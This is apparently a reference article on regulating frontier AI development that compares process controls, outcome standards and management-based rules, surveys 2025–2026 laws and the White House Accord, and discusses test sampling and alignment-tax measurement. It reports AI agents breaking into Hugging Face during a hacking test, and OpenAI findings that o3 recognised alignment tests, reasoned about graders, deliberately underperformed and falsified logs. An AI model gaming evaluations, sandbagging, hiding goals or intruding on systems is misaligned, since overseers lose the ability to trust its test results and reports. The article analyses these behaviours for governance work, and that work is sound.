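# Enforcing process controls on AI development without degrading capability or output quality

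## What process controls on AI development are and what they protect

Process controls on AI development are rules about how a company builds and tests an AI model, rather than what the finished model may do. Such a rule might require a developer to filter its training data, run a particular test before release, or leave a certain signal out of training. Regulators have governed medicines, food and aircraft partly in this way for decades, but most of the AI rules now in force date from 2025 or 2026.

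A required step can make the product worse, and so can the inspections and penalties that come with it. Patients get no protection from a medicine that nobody can manufacture, for example, and regulators learn very little from a safety test once developers have learned to pass it. Whether anyone can enforce a process control without this damage depends on the stage of development it applies to and what it is meant to preserve.

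### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Developers build one in roughly five stages, although the stages overlap and teams often return to earlier ones.

AI development starts with pretraining, in which engineers train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. The network is in effect a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts these numbers to make the next predictions slightly better. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. A rule can apply to the data (what a developer may collect, must remove or must document) or to the amount of computation, which several laws use to determine which developers they cover.

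Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. This does much to turn a text predictor into an assistant. A rule at this stage could require certain types of examples, such as refusals of requests for weapon designs, or forbid others.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A rule could bar developers from scoring this text. A rule could also apply to the computers used for training, since a model at this stage may be executing code and trying to reach a network.

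In an evaluation, staff and outside experts test what the model can do, including dangerous things, and how it behaves under pressure. Rules can specify which tests to run, when to run them, who runs them, and what happens after a bad result. Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball credits that incident with starting the latest push for safety rules and cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months earlier.

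The last stage is release, usually to a company's own staff first and to customers later. Rules at this stage can require documentation, monitoring and incident reports. Developers also keep modifying models after release through more fine-tuning or RL, so the "finished model" in a statute may be a different model a few months later.

### Three kinds of rule

A process control, in the strict sense, fixes how a firm makes or tests a product. For example, US federal rules bar the sale of unpasteurised packaged drinking milk across state lines. The most common pasteurisation method holds the milk at 72°C for at least 15 seconds. In AI, China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets a similar rule for text. A developer must sample each source of training data and leave out any source with too much illegal or harmful content. Both rules apply whether or not the product would have hurt anyone.

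An outcome standard specifies what a product must or must not do and leaves the method to the maker. For example, EU food law caps the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes* at 100 colony-forming units per gram in many ready-to-eat foods on sale, and producers may use heat, acid, salt or cleanliness to meet the limit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, includes an outcome standard for AI and lets each company choose how to meet it. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company is to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

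A management-based rule requires a firm to write its own plan for controlling a risk, follow the plan and document that it did. US juice processors, for example, have to analyse the hazards in their own plant, decide where to control them and keep records. California's SB 53 similarly requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and leaves most of the framework's content to them.

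Real regulations mix the three. The juice rule imposes a planning duty, but it also sets a numerical target by requiring the treatment to cut the relevant germs by a factor of 100,000. A management-based rule can also turn into a process control. SB 53 prohibits large developers from departing from their own published frameworks, so a large developer that chooses to write a training step into its framework must then carry it out.

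### Three qualities that a rule can protect or damage

"Quality" is too loose a word for judging such rules, because at least three different things go by that name.

Capability is what the model can do at its best, such as solving a hard programming problem when a skilled user asks in the right way. Useful outputs are what people actually get. A model can be capable without giving useful outputs. For example, it may be able to identify which household chemicals are dangerous to mix but refuse to tell a worried parent, a failure called over-refusal.

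The third is trustworthy evidence of safety, which depends on the tests, logs and reports around the model as much as on the model itself. Good evidence lets someone outside the team predict how the model will behave. Evidence gets worse when a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently (evaluation awareness), or when the people writing the report have a reason to slant it.

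Suppose a regulator forbids developers to score the chain of thought during RL. The ban is meant to preserve the chain of thought as evidence of the model's behavior, since a model rewarded for clean-looking reasoning may learn to produce it whatever it goes on to do. But developers also lose a tool for making the reasoning short, readable and polite, so customers who read it get a somewhat worse product. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how much it protects the evidence and how much it worsens the product.

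Process controls can also distort the evidence they rely on. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, included a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports the view of Holden Karnofsky, one of the originators of such policies, that the earlier commitments created pressure to underplay the model's capability in internal risk assessments. Everyone who contributes to such an assessment knows that a finding of high capability could halt the company's main project.

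This testimony is somewhat less credible because Karnofsky was explaining why his own company had loosened a rule. He also reported pressure to underplay, which is a weaker claim than saying that anyone did. Still, as an insider who helped with the original design, he was well placed to notice the pressure, and the admission does not flatter the company.

### Step cost and enforcement cost

The pause commitment shows why it helps to separate the effect of a required step from the effect of enforcing it. The accounting below is this reference's own and is not a standard formula in regulation:

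total loss = (quality without the step − quality with the step done willingly) + (quality with the step done willingly − quality with the step enforced)

The first bracket is the step loss, the quality lost by carrying out the step, even when a developer does so willingly. The second is the enforcement loss, the further quality lost because someone checks the step and punishes breaches. The middle term cancels, so the total is quality without the rule minus quality under the enforced rule. Separating the two losses is useful because they have different remedies. Better engineering reduces the step loss, while reducing the enforcement loss takes a better-written rule or a better way of checking.

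In a hypothetical example, a model solves 80 of 100 programming tasks when its developer trains it on unfiltered data. When the developer voluntarily filters out dangerous material, the model solves 78, because the filter also removes some harmless chemistry and security text. Filtering then becomes compulsory. The developer switches to an older, cruder filter that inspectors already know, and stops improving it because every change requires new paperwork. The model now solves 73. Of the 7 tasks lost, 2 are due to filtering itself and 5 to the way it was enforced.

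Either bracketed term can be negative, which means a gain. A filter that removes junk along with dangerous documents may make the model more capable. Enforcement can also help, because an inspector may find that a willing developer has misconfigured the filter without noticing.

The sum has to be worked out separately for each quality, because programming scores, rates of needless refusal and the accuracy of a risk assessment have no common unit. In Anthropic's case the relevant quality is the accuracy of its risk assessments. Doing the assessments willingly presumably improved the evidence, so the step itself counts as a gain. Karnofsky attributes the harm to tying a pause to the result. That harm belongs in the second bracket, as an effect of enforcement, even though the company was enforcing the rule on itself.

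The middle quantity is hard to estimate. Once a rule binds everybody, nobody can observe what a willing developer would have done, so estimates have to come from experiments or from companies that adopted the measure before it was required. The calculation also leaves out the rule's benefit. A loss of 7 tasks may be worth accepting if the filter keeps a nerve-agent recipe out of circulation.

### What governments require and companies have promised, as of December 2026

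Most current instruments do not prescribe how developers train a model. The table lists each instrument's date, its legal force, and whether it prescribes a step in training, including collecting and selecting training data.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Main demands | Training step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Binding | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; for models with systemic risk also testing, risk mitigation and incident reports | No: plan, test and report |
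| EU code of practice for those models | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the Act | Safety framework, evaluations, model reports, copyright measures | In part: limits on crawling the web for data |
| California SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Binding state law | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | No: plan and report |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Binding state law, not yet in effect | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | No: plan and report |
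| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Binding state law | Annual independent audit of compliance | No: audit |
| China GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect since 1 November 2025 | Recommended national standard | Screen training data; test the model's answers | Yes: data screening |
| Australian proposal | 10 November 2026 | Announcement only | Security controls, risk management, outside evaluation, incident notices, published frameworks, response to updated rules | No: plan, test and report |
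| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Monitoring in training and deployment, internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No: monitoring and audit |
| Commitments under the Accord | 3 December 2026; due by 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Voluntary | Auditor, roadmap for technical controls, minimum internal standards | No: plan and audit |

Only two of the nine entries govern what goes into a model, and both do so at the data stage. China's standard requires training data to be screened. The EU code commits its signatories to respect websites' machine-readable opt-outs from crawling, and it mentions data filtering as a possible safety measure but doesn't require it. None of the nine prescribes how to fine-tune a model or what reward to use in RL. The steps that today's rules require therefore probably do little direct harm to capability, and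 most of the risk lies in how enforcement affects the tests and reports.

In the United States, the federal government has mostly favoured voluntary safeguards while states write binding duties, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Connecticut, which is not in the table, has taken a narrower approach, with internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would go further by mandating evaluations before deployment, independent audits and ways to shut down a dangerous system, but none has become law.

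Australia's plan is the newest and vaguest attempt at a binding regime. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six intended duties, which a new regulator would enforce with "significant penalties". The government has published no draft bill, start date or test for which companies count as frontier developers. The duty closest to a process control is to maintain security controls "across all stages of development and deployment". Depending on the drafting, that could mean a general obligation to be careful or a detailed list of what a training cluster must have. The government announced the plan on the day it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, which may explain the plan's emphasis on security and rapid notification.

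The White House Accord is harder to classify because its first layer covers monitoring of capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", but monitoring a training run is different from prescribing how to conduct it. The other layers are an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both honour it with quite different tests. Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Coverage is also incomplete. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed, while Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but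 did not sign.

On 3 December 2026 the administration and the signatories (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI) set dates for these promises. TNOnline's *EUA* reports that the White House published its statement on X. Each company is to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the statement as saying that the companies are also to announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls" by that day. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes a weaker commitment on the board committee, which the companies "will aim to" have meet by that January date.

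The deadlines add some pressure but no legal force, and Semafor still calls the Accord nonbinding in the report that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) excerpts. The order of the dates is also a little odd, since the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. TNOnline reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that they stressed that audits of internal safety controls need standards. The firms under audit will therefore have a large say in what the auditors look for.

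## Deciding whether to control the process or test the finished model

A regulator who wants to go beyond today's planning duties can either prescribe how developers build a model or set a standard for the finished one. One reason to test the finished model is that it is what people use. Medicine regulators faced the same choice with injectable drugs and decided to control the factory as well, mostly because tests of the product reveal so little.

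### How little a sample reveals

Suppose that 1% of the vials in a batch contain live bacteria and a laboratory tests 20 vials from the batch. The chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the laboratory catches the bad batch only 18% of the time. To catch it 95% of the time, it would need to test 299 vials, which nobody could sell afterwards because the test involves opening them. Rarer faults are much harder to find. Nelson Labs, a testing company, calculates that if one unit in 1,000 is contaminated, a sample of 20 exposes the problem 2% of the time and a sample of 40 only 3.9%.

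*1211 Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles*, a chapter of the US compendium of drug standards, defines the sterility of a batch as a probability. Manufacturers who sterilise vials with heat usually aim for about a one-in-a-million chance that any given vial is contaminated. To confirm that by sampling, they would have to test about 3 million vials and find none contaminated.

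They can confirm it through the process instead, because heat kills bacteria at a predictable rate. Suppose each minute at 121°C kills 90% of the toughest spores. A vial that starts with a million spores has about one left after 6 minutes, and after 12 minutes the chance of a single survivor is about one in a million. An inspector who measures the temperature and time therefore learns more about the unopened vials than any affordable number of tests could show.

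US drug law follows the same reasoning. Since Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962, a medicine has counted as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding rules for the production process, even if the medicine passes every test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can therefore act without first finding a contaminated vial. Federal rules still require a sterility test on every batch that a company labels sterile. The process rules cover problems that testing a sample misses, but they make the regulator rely on factory records, which firms have sometimes falsified.

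The same calculation applies to a language model. Suppose testers run 10,000 prompts and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. At 95% confidence, the testers can rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. A model with that rate would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses.

Models are easier to test than vials in one way, because prompts cost little to run and testing doesn't use up the product. A developer that ran 10 million prompts without a failure, and could reliably judge all the answers, would lower the limit to about 300 failures in a billion. But that figure holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of real use, and people who want something forbidden will keep rewording the request until it works. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that red-teaming, in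 which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, favours scenarios that somebody has already imagined. They compare it to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

AI has no equivalent of the 90%-per-minute rule, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy GMP. Nobody knows by what factor a given amount of safety training cuts the rate of dangerous answers, least of all in situations the training didn't cover. Tests are weak evidence about rare failures, as the sampling argument shows, but it doesn't follow that a required training step would do any better.

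### Products that behave differently under test

Sampling also assumes that an item behaves in the test as it does in use. Volkswagen deliberately violated this assumption. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and ran the full emission controls only during the test. In normal driving, some of these cars emitted harmful nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The cars would have passed the laboratory test however often it was repeated. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* traces the discovery to a West Virginia University team that had measured the cars' emissions independently in 2014, in a project with the International Council on Clean Transportation.

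Truck-engine makers had done much the same in the 1990s. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how the companies programmed engines to meet the standard at the speeds and loads used in the official test and to pollute more on long drives. The paper concludes that outcome rules can only be as effective as the tests behind them.

The gap between laboratory and road emissions also extended well beyond cars with openly fraudulent software. *Does the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) really fail* compares results that the German, French and British authorities published after the scandal for 134 diesel cars. All passed the official laboratory test, apart from a few minor exceedances. When the authorities drove the same speed profile on a road, the 78 newer cars averaged 377 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, 4.7 times the limit. Manufacturers blamed the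 cold weather, and a car whose controls work badly at 10°C is not necessarily cheating. But 16% of the newer cars met the limit on the road, so the technology to meet it existed.

Europe's response suggests that a gamed test does not always call for process controls. Regulators kept the outcome standard and improved the test by having cars carry portable instruments on real roads. According to ICCT (2016), the measurements were at first used only for monitoring. From September 2017, new models had to stay within 2.1 times the laboratory limit, which was due to tighten to 1.5 times by January 2020. Valverde Morales, Clairotte and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road Emissions of Euro 6d-TEMP Vehicles*, found that the wide range of driving conditions had forced manufacturers to fit effective exhaust treatment. By 2025, according to TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025),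 NOx from diesel cars had fallen almost to the level of petrol cars.

Some of the old problem remains at the limits of the new test. *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions* reports that three diesel cars approved under the new rules emitted a median of 34 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on a city route, but 318 under hard, dynamic driving.

On-road testing worked because an instrument on the exhaust pipe measures the pollutant itself, and because an on-road test is hard for the car's software to distinguish from an ordinary trip. AI testers would like the same two advantages, but evaluation awareness threatens both.

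The most detailed measurements are in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" in its chain of thought, and that this recognition affected how often it misbehaved. To find the source of this habit, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of o3 from part of its RL training, before any safety training. During that period, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks concerned alignment. In tests of engineering ability, the share stayed at zero.

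A quiz experiment makes it less likely that the rise came only from the model becoming more talkative. The researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. In a control version, scoring below the same threshold would block deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training only in the first version. In a separate test, which tempted the model to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight became more common while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

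Later training did not reliably remove the habit. The researchers also tracked a broader category they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. Between the late RL version and the deployed one, the rate of metagaming barely changed on an impossible coding task (62.1% to 58.3%). On the quiz it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%, but the researchers cannot yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for good reasons or had only stopped writing such thoughts down.

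These figures come from one company's models and from scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. In samples of ordinary use, the researchers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns and 0.01% of internal coding conversations. Metagaming also did not always go with better behaviour under test. In many scenarios the model misbehaved as often as before or more often. Even so, the log test gives a regulator a problem that Volkswagen's cars did not, because nobody wrote evaluation awareness into o3 and there is no component to remove. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software, so investigators could find it and the law could ban it.

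An inspector who saw only the deployed model's results on the log test would probably have been reassured. The doubt comes from comparing those results with an earlier version's. This is a good reason to let inspectors collect evidence from the development process, but not yet a reason to prescribe how developers train their models.

### Why an outcome standard is still attractive

An outcome standard leaves firms free to find better methods. For this reason, the Mercatus Center, a US research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, argues that well-crafted outcome standards are often more effective and efficient than rules on design. A rule on method can tie firms to the methods the regulator knew about when writing it.

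A process control can also miss the harm it is meant to prevent. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. A developer could obey the ban and still produce a discriminatory model, because other variables, such as postcodes, can stand in for race. The ban might even stop the developer from checking for discrimination. A limit on discriminatory results would at least target the harm itself.

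In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht objects that outcome rules borrowed from product law miss some of the worst dangers, because a company could lose control of a model it uses only internally. Product law does have this gap, but a legislature could close it by applying the standard to internal use. Leicht also objects that such rules ignore trade-offs. The knowledge that makes a model a good tutor also makes it useful to criminals, and a rule that counts only harms ignores the value of the tutoring. This objection is harder to answer, but it applies just as much to many process controls, such as a mandatory data filter, which also ignores that value.

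### Conditions for each kind of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) reduces the choice to two questions about an industry. The first is how much it costs the government to measure the harm, or something that closely tracks it. The second is how uniform the industry is, meaning how similarly its firms operate now and how stable their technology is over time. The table gives the paper's answer in this reference's terms.

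| | Similar firms, stable technology | Varied firms or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is cheap to measure | Outcome standard or process control; the outcome standard is usually cheaper | Outcome standard |
| Harm is costly to measure | Process control | Management-based rule |

Food processing is one of their examples of the bottom-right cell. Plants differ, and inspectors cannot see or smell most dangerous germs, so the rules rely on each company's own plan, as with the juice processors. The reasoning is that firms know their operations better than the government does. But they won't necessarily use that knowledge for the public's benefit, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not carry out costly plans properly unless the rule is designed to make them. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash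 judge the results of such approaches "unlikely to be significant or reliable enough" to be the mainstay of environmental protection, even though Coglianese also helped make the case for them with Lazer.

Coglianese and Crum put AI in the bottom-right cell because its uses are so varied and its methods change so quickly. But they are considering all of AI, from cancer screening to social media feeds, and frontier models are a narrower case. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten US firms that build them, and these firms follow broadly the same stages of development.

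The methods used within those stages change much faster. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Around the time the governor vetoed it, OpenAI introduced o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. A process control is therefore more likely to last if it governs something that changes slowly, such as record-keeping or computer security, than if it specifies a training method.

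A regulator can also combine required tests with the power to block a release, as the FDA does for new drugs. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation. They write that for it to be workable, the regulator must be able to identify the product and the firms that make it. It also needs tests that measure known risks, and it must be able to see whether firms are developing products and carrying out the tests. These conditions are easier to meet in an industry with a manageable number of firms.

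Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Fine-tuning can change a model's risks after approval, which makes it unclear when the result counts as a new product. Nobody has a reliable list of the ways a more capable model could cause a catastrophe, whereas doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but a thief can steal and run a model that its developer decided not to release.

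Carpenter and Ezell do not treat these as permanent obstacles. The US drug law of 1906 gave the government no veto over new medicines. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962, as testing methods improved. Training a frontier model also takes large data centres, which are difficult to hide. Drug regulation also falls short of its own ideal. Companies owed 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26. Carpenter and Ezell concede that society may not be able to recover from the worst AI failures and learn from them, which is the weak point in their reply.

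These criteria suggest asking first whether outsiders can measure the harm at the rate that matters, and whether the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it. If both are true, an outcome standard is the best choice, and an approval requirement may also be feasible. If not, a process control makes sense where someone has shown that a method works and the method is likely to stay current for several years. If no method meets those conditions, the fallback is a management-based rule, which needs outside checks because the firm writes its own plan.

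### Weapons, concealed goals and stolen weights

Refusing help with weapons is the best candidate for an outcome standard. The harmful event is fairly easy to define, experts can judge whether an answer would really help, and testers can try thousands of approaches. Developers also use different methods, including refusal training, output filters and removal of dangerous training data, and a regulator has little reason to choose among them. The standard could cap both the share of attacks that succeed and the share of harmless questions the model refuses, since a model that refused everything would otherwise pass.

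The sampling problem still applies. If people made a million serious attempts in a year, about 300 could succeed even if none of 10,000 similar test prompts did, and one success could be too many. Developers should therefore also have to monitor real use, the closest equivalent to an on-road test. If a company publishes its model's weights (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), users can remove the refusals through fine-tuning, so testers should try that before scoring the model. Removing dangerous data before training may then be the only lasting safeguard, which strengthens the argument for a process control.

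A concealed goal, which a model pursues while hiding it from its developer, is close to the opposite case. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that a model has no such goal, because a model that had one would have a reason to behave well there. The ambiguous result on the log test illustrates this difficulty. But a strict process control would need a training method that reliably prevents concealed goals, and nobody has demonstrated one.

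This leaves a management-based rule, which could require developers to keep versions from throughout training, track evaluation awareness across them, explain sudden changes and give outside researchers access. A narrow process control, such as a ban on scoring the chain of thought, could also protect the evidence. OpenAI warns that a model trained directly against metagaming may just hide it better. These measures depend on developers reporting findings that could delay their products, and Karnofsky's account of pressure to underplay capability is a reason not to rely on their word alone.

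Theft of model weights calls for a process control. Tests of the finished model are irrelevant because the weakness is in the company's computers and staff, and a thief may steal the weights before the model is finished. An outcome standard that penalised developers after a theft would come too late, since nobody can recall copied weights, and some thefts may never be discovered. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue more generally that regulation should cover a developer's activities as a whole, including how it handles secrets and watches for sabotage by insiders.

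Unlike safety training, security also includes steps whose effects engineers can calculate in advance. For example, if a computing cluster can send out at most 10 megabytes per second, a thief needs more than a day to copy a one-terabyte file of weights over that connection, which gives the security team time to notice. A rule could require such a limit, along with encrypted storage and two people's approval for any copy. The rule would not stop an insider who walks out with a disk, and attackers will look for weaknesses it doesn't cover. Its requirements should therefore be a minimum, supplemented by a security plan and regular break-in attempts by hired experts to test the whole arrangement.

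## Measuring what a required training step costs in capability and usefulness

A regulator who requires a training step needs to know how much worse it makes the model. Filtering a model's training data or training it to refuse certain requests can change its answers, while encrypting its stored weights doesn't. The first thing to measure is how much performance even a willing developer would lose by carrying out the step. Published estimates range from a loss of 31 percentage points in reasoning accuracy to a small gain. Much of that range comes from differences in method and in how carefully the researchers carried out the step.

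### Comparing models with and without the step

The basic procedure is to produce two models that differ only in the step. Both start from the same model and use the same amount of computation. Both then take the same tests of safety and of several abilities (and, for a rule about the chain of thought, of how readable the reasoning is). *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a new method of safety training, writes the result for reasoning as

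Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the model's weights before safety training, θ for the weights afterwards, and J for reasoning performance. If Δ is negative, its size is the alignment tax, also called the safety tax. If Δ is zero or positive, there is no tax. This is a better definition than the one in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which says that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance and so assumes the answer.

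A before-and-after comparison can still mislead developers about what caused a loss in capability. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama3-8B to prefer the safer of two answers, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 75.4% to 62.6%. When they instead trained the same model to prefer the more helpful answer, using the same dataset, accuracy fell to 60.0%, so most of the loss probably came from this sort of extra training in general. To isolate the effect of a safety step, a developer therefore needs a third model that gets the same amount of extra training on neutral examples.

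Measuring the effect of a step during pretraining is much more expensive, because it requires training two models from scratch, one with the step and one without. Without the second model, developers can't know how much capability or usefulness the step removed. For instance, the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left certain viral genomes out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed if it had been trained on them.

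Even a clean comparison measures the trade-off between safety and capability at only one level of safety. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) compares two kinds of safety training on s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length. Training on blunt refusals cut harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8% and average reasoning accuracy from 63.4% to 32.5%. Training on SafeChain, a set of refusals with long written reasoning, cut harmful answers only to 30.8% and accuracy to 56.3%. With SafeChain, the model lost about 0.24 points of accuracy for each point of harm removed, against 0.52 with blunt refusals. But removing the last few harmful answers may reduce accuracy the most, and these two results can't show whether SafeChain would lower accuracy just as much if it removed as many.

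Researchers can compare how much different methods reduce a model's usefulness by running each method at several strengths and comparing results across the whole range. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did this for two ways of removing medical knowledge, deleting whole documents and deleting only the offending tokens (words or parts of words). They varied the share of text removed between 3% and 50% and trained a model at each setting. For any given loss of the model's medical ability, deleting tokens reduced its biology ability less than deleting documents did. A regulator can use a result like this without first deciding how much safety to demand.

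### How many questions the comparison needs

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right and the required step lowers this to 79%. A different set of questions would have given slightly different scores, so the testers need enough questions to distinguish the drop from luck. If each model answers its own random set, the number of questions per model is about

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the accuracy and d is the drop. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop (80% power). With p = 0.8 and d = 0.01, n is about 25,000. With 1,000 questions, the testers would detect the one-point drop only about 8% of the time, and the smallest drop they could reliably detect would be 5 points.

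Giving both models the same questions helps a lot, because a question that both get right, or both get wrong, says nothing about the difference between them. Suppose that only the original model is right on 3% of questions and only the modified one on 2%. The drop is still one point, but the number of questions falls to

n = (0.05 − 0.01²)(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.01²

or about 3,900. If the models disagreed on 10% of questions instead of 5%, it would be about 7,800. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this question-by-question comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) adds that a model's answers to one question vary between attempts, and that this usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. In controlled experiments, averaging over repeated attempts lets researchers detect differences several times smaller.

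Many published results fall short of this. The 10-point fall that Huang and colleagues measured for SafeChain on AIME24, a competition maths test with 30 problems, is a difference of 3 problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 51.5%. Those percentages fit the 198-question version of the test, so the fall is 14 questions. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, they could differ that much by chance. Chance could not plausibly explain the 23-point fall on GPQA after training on blunt refusals. The problem extends well beyond safety research. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

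A test that finds no drop is weak evidence that there is none, since a small test would usually miss one. To show that a step is harmless, a developer should choose a margin in advance, such as one point, and show that the whole range of plausible losses lies inside it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such margins and compares two samples from the same model to check how large a difference appears when nothing has changed. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so the question counts above are probably minimums.

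Chance affects scores through training as well as through the choice of questions. Two training runs with the same recipe but different random starting values end with slightly different scores. Ideally, a developer would train several models with the step and several without, which is affordable for small models but not for frontier ones.

### Safety fine-tuning

The first evidence that a training step can reduce capability came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers supply the reward. The survey credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study, which found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they tested was averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF. These results are now mainly of historical interest because both the models and the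 training have changed so much.

The question came up again in 2025 with reasoning models. Huang and colleagues tested s1.1-32B and two other models built on the same base, a DeepSeek model and LIMO. The table gives each model's GPQA accuracy and the share of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

| Model | Safety training | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
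| | Blunt refusals | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| | SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek 32B | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| | Blunt refusals | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| | SafeChain | 54.5% | 42.1% |
| LIMO 32B | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| | Blunt refusals | 34.8% | 1.2% |
| | SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5% |

Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO's accuracy by 8 points and made it no safer. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point, or 2 questions. Huang and colleagues suspect its loss was smaller because another DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what the model already produced.

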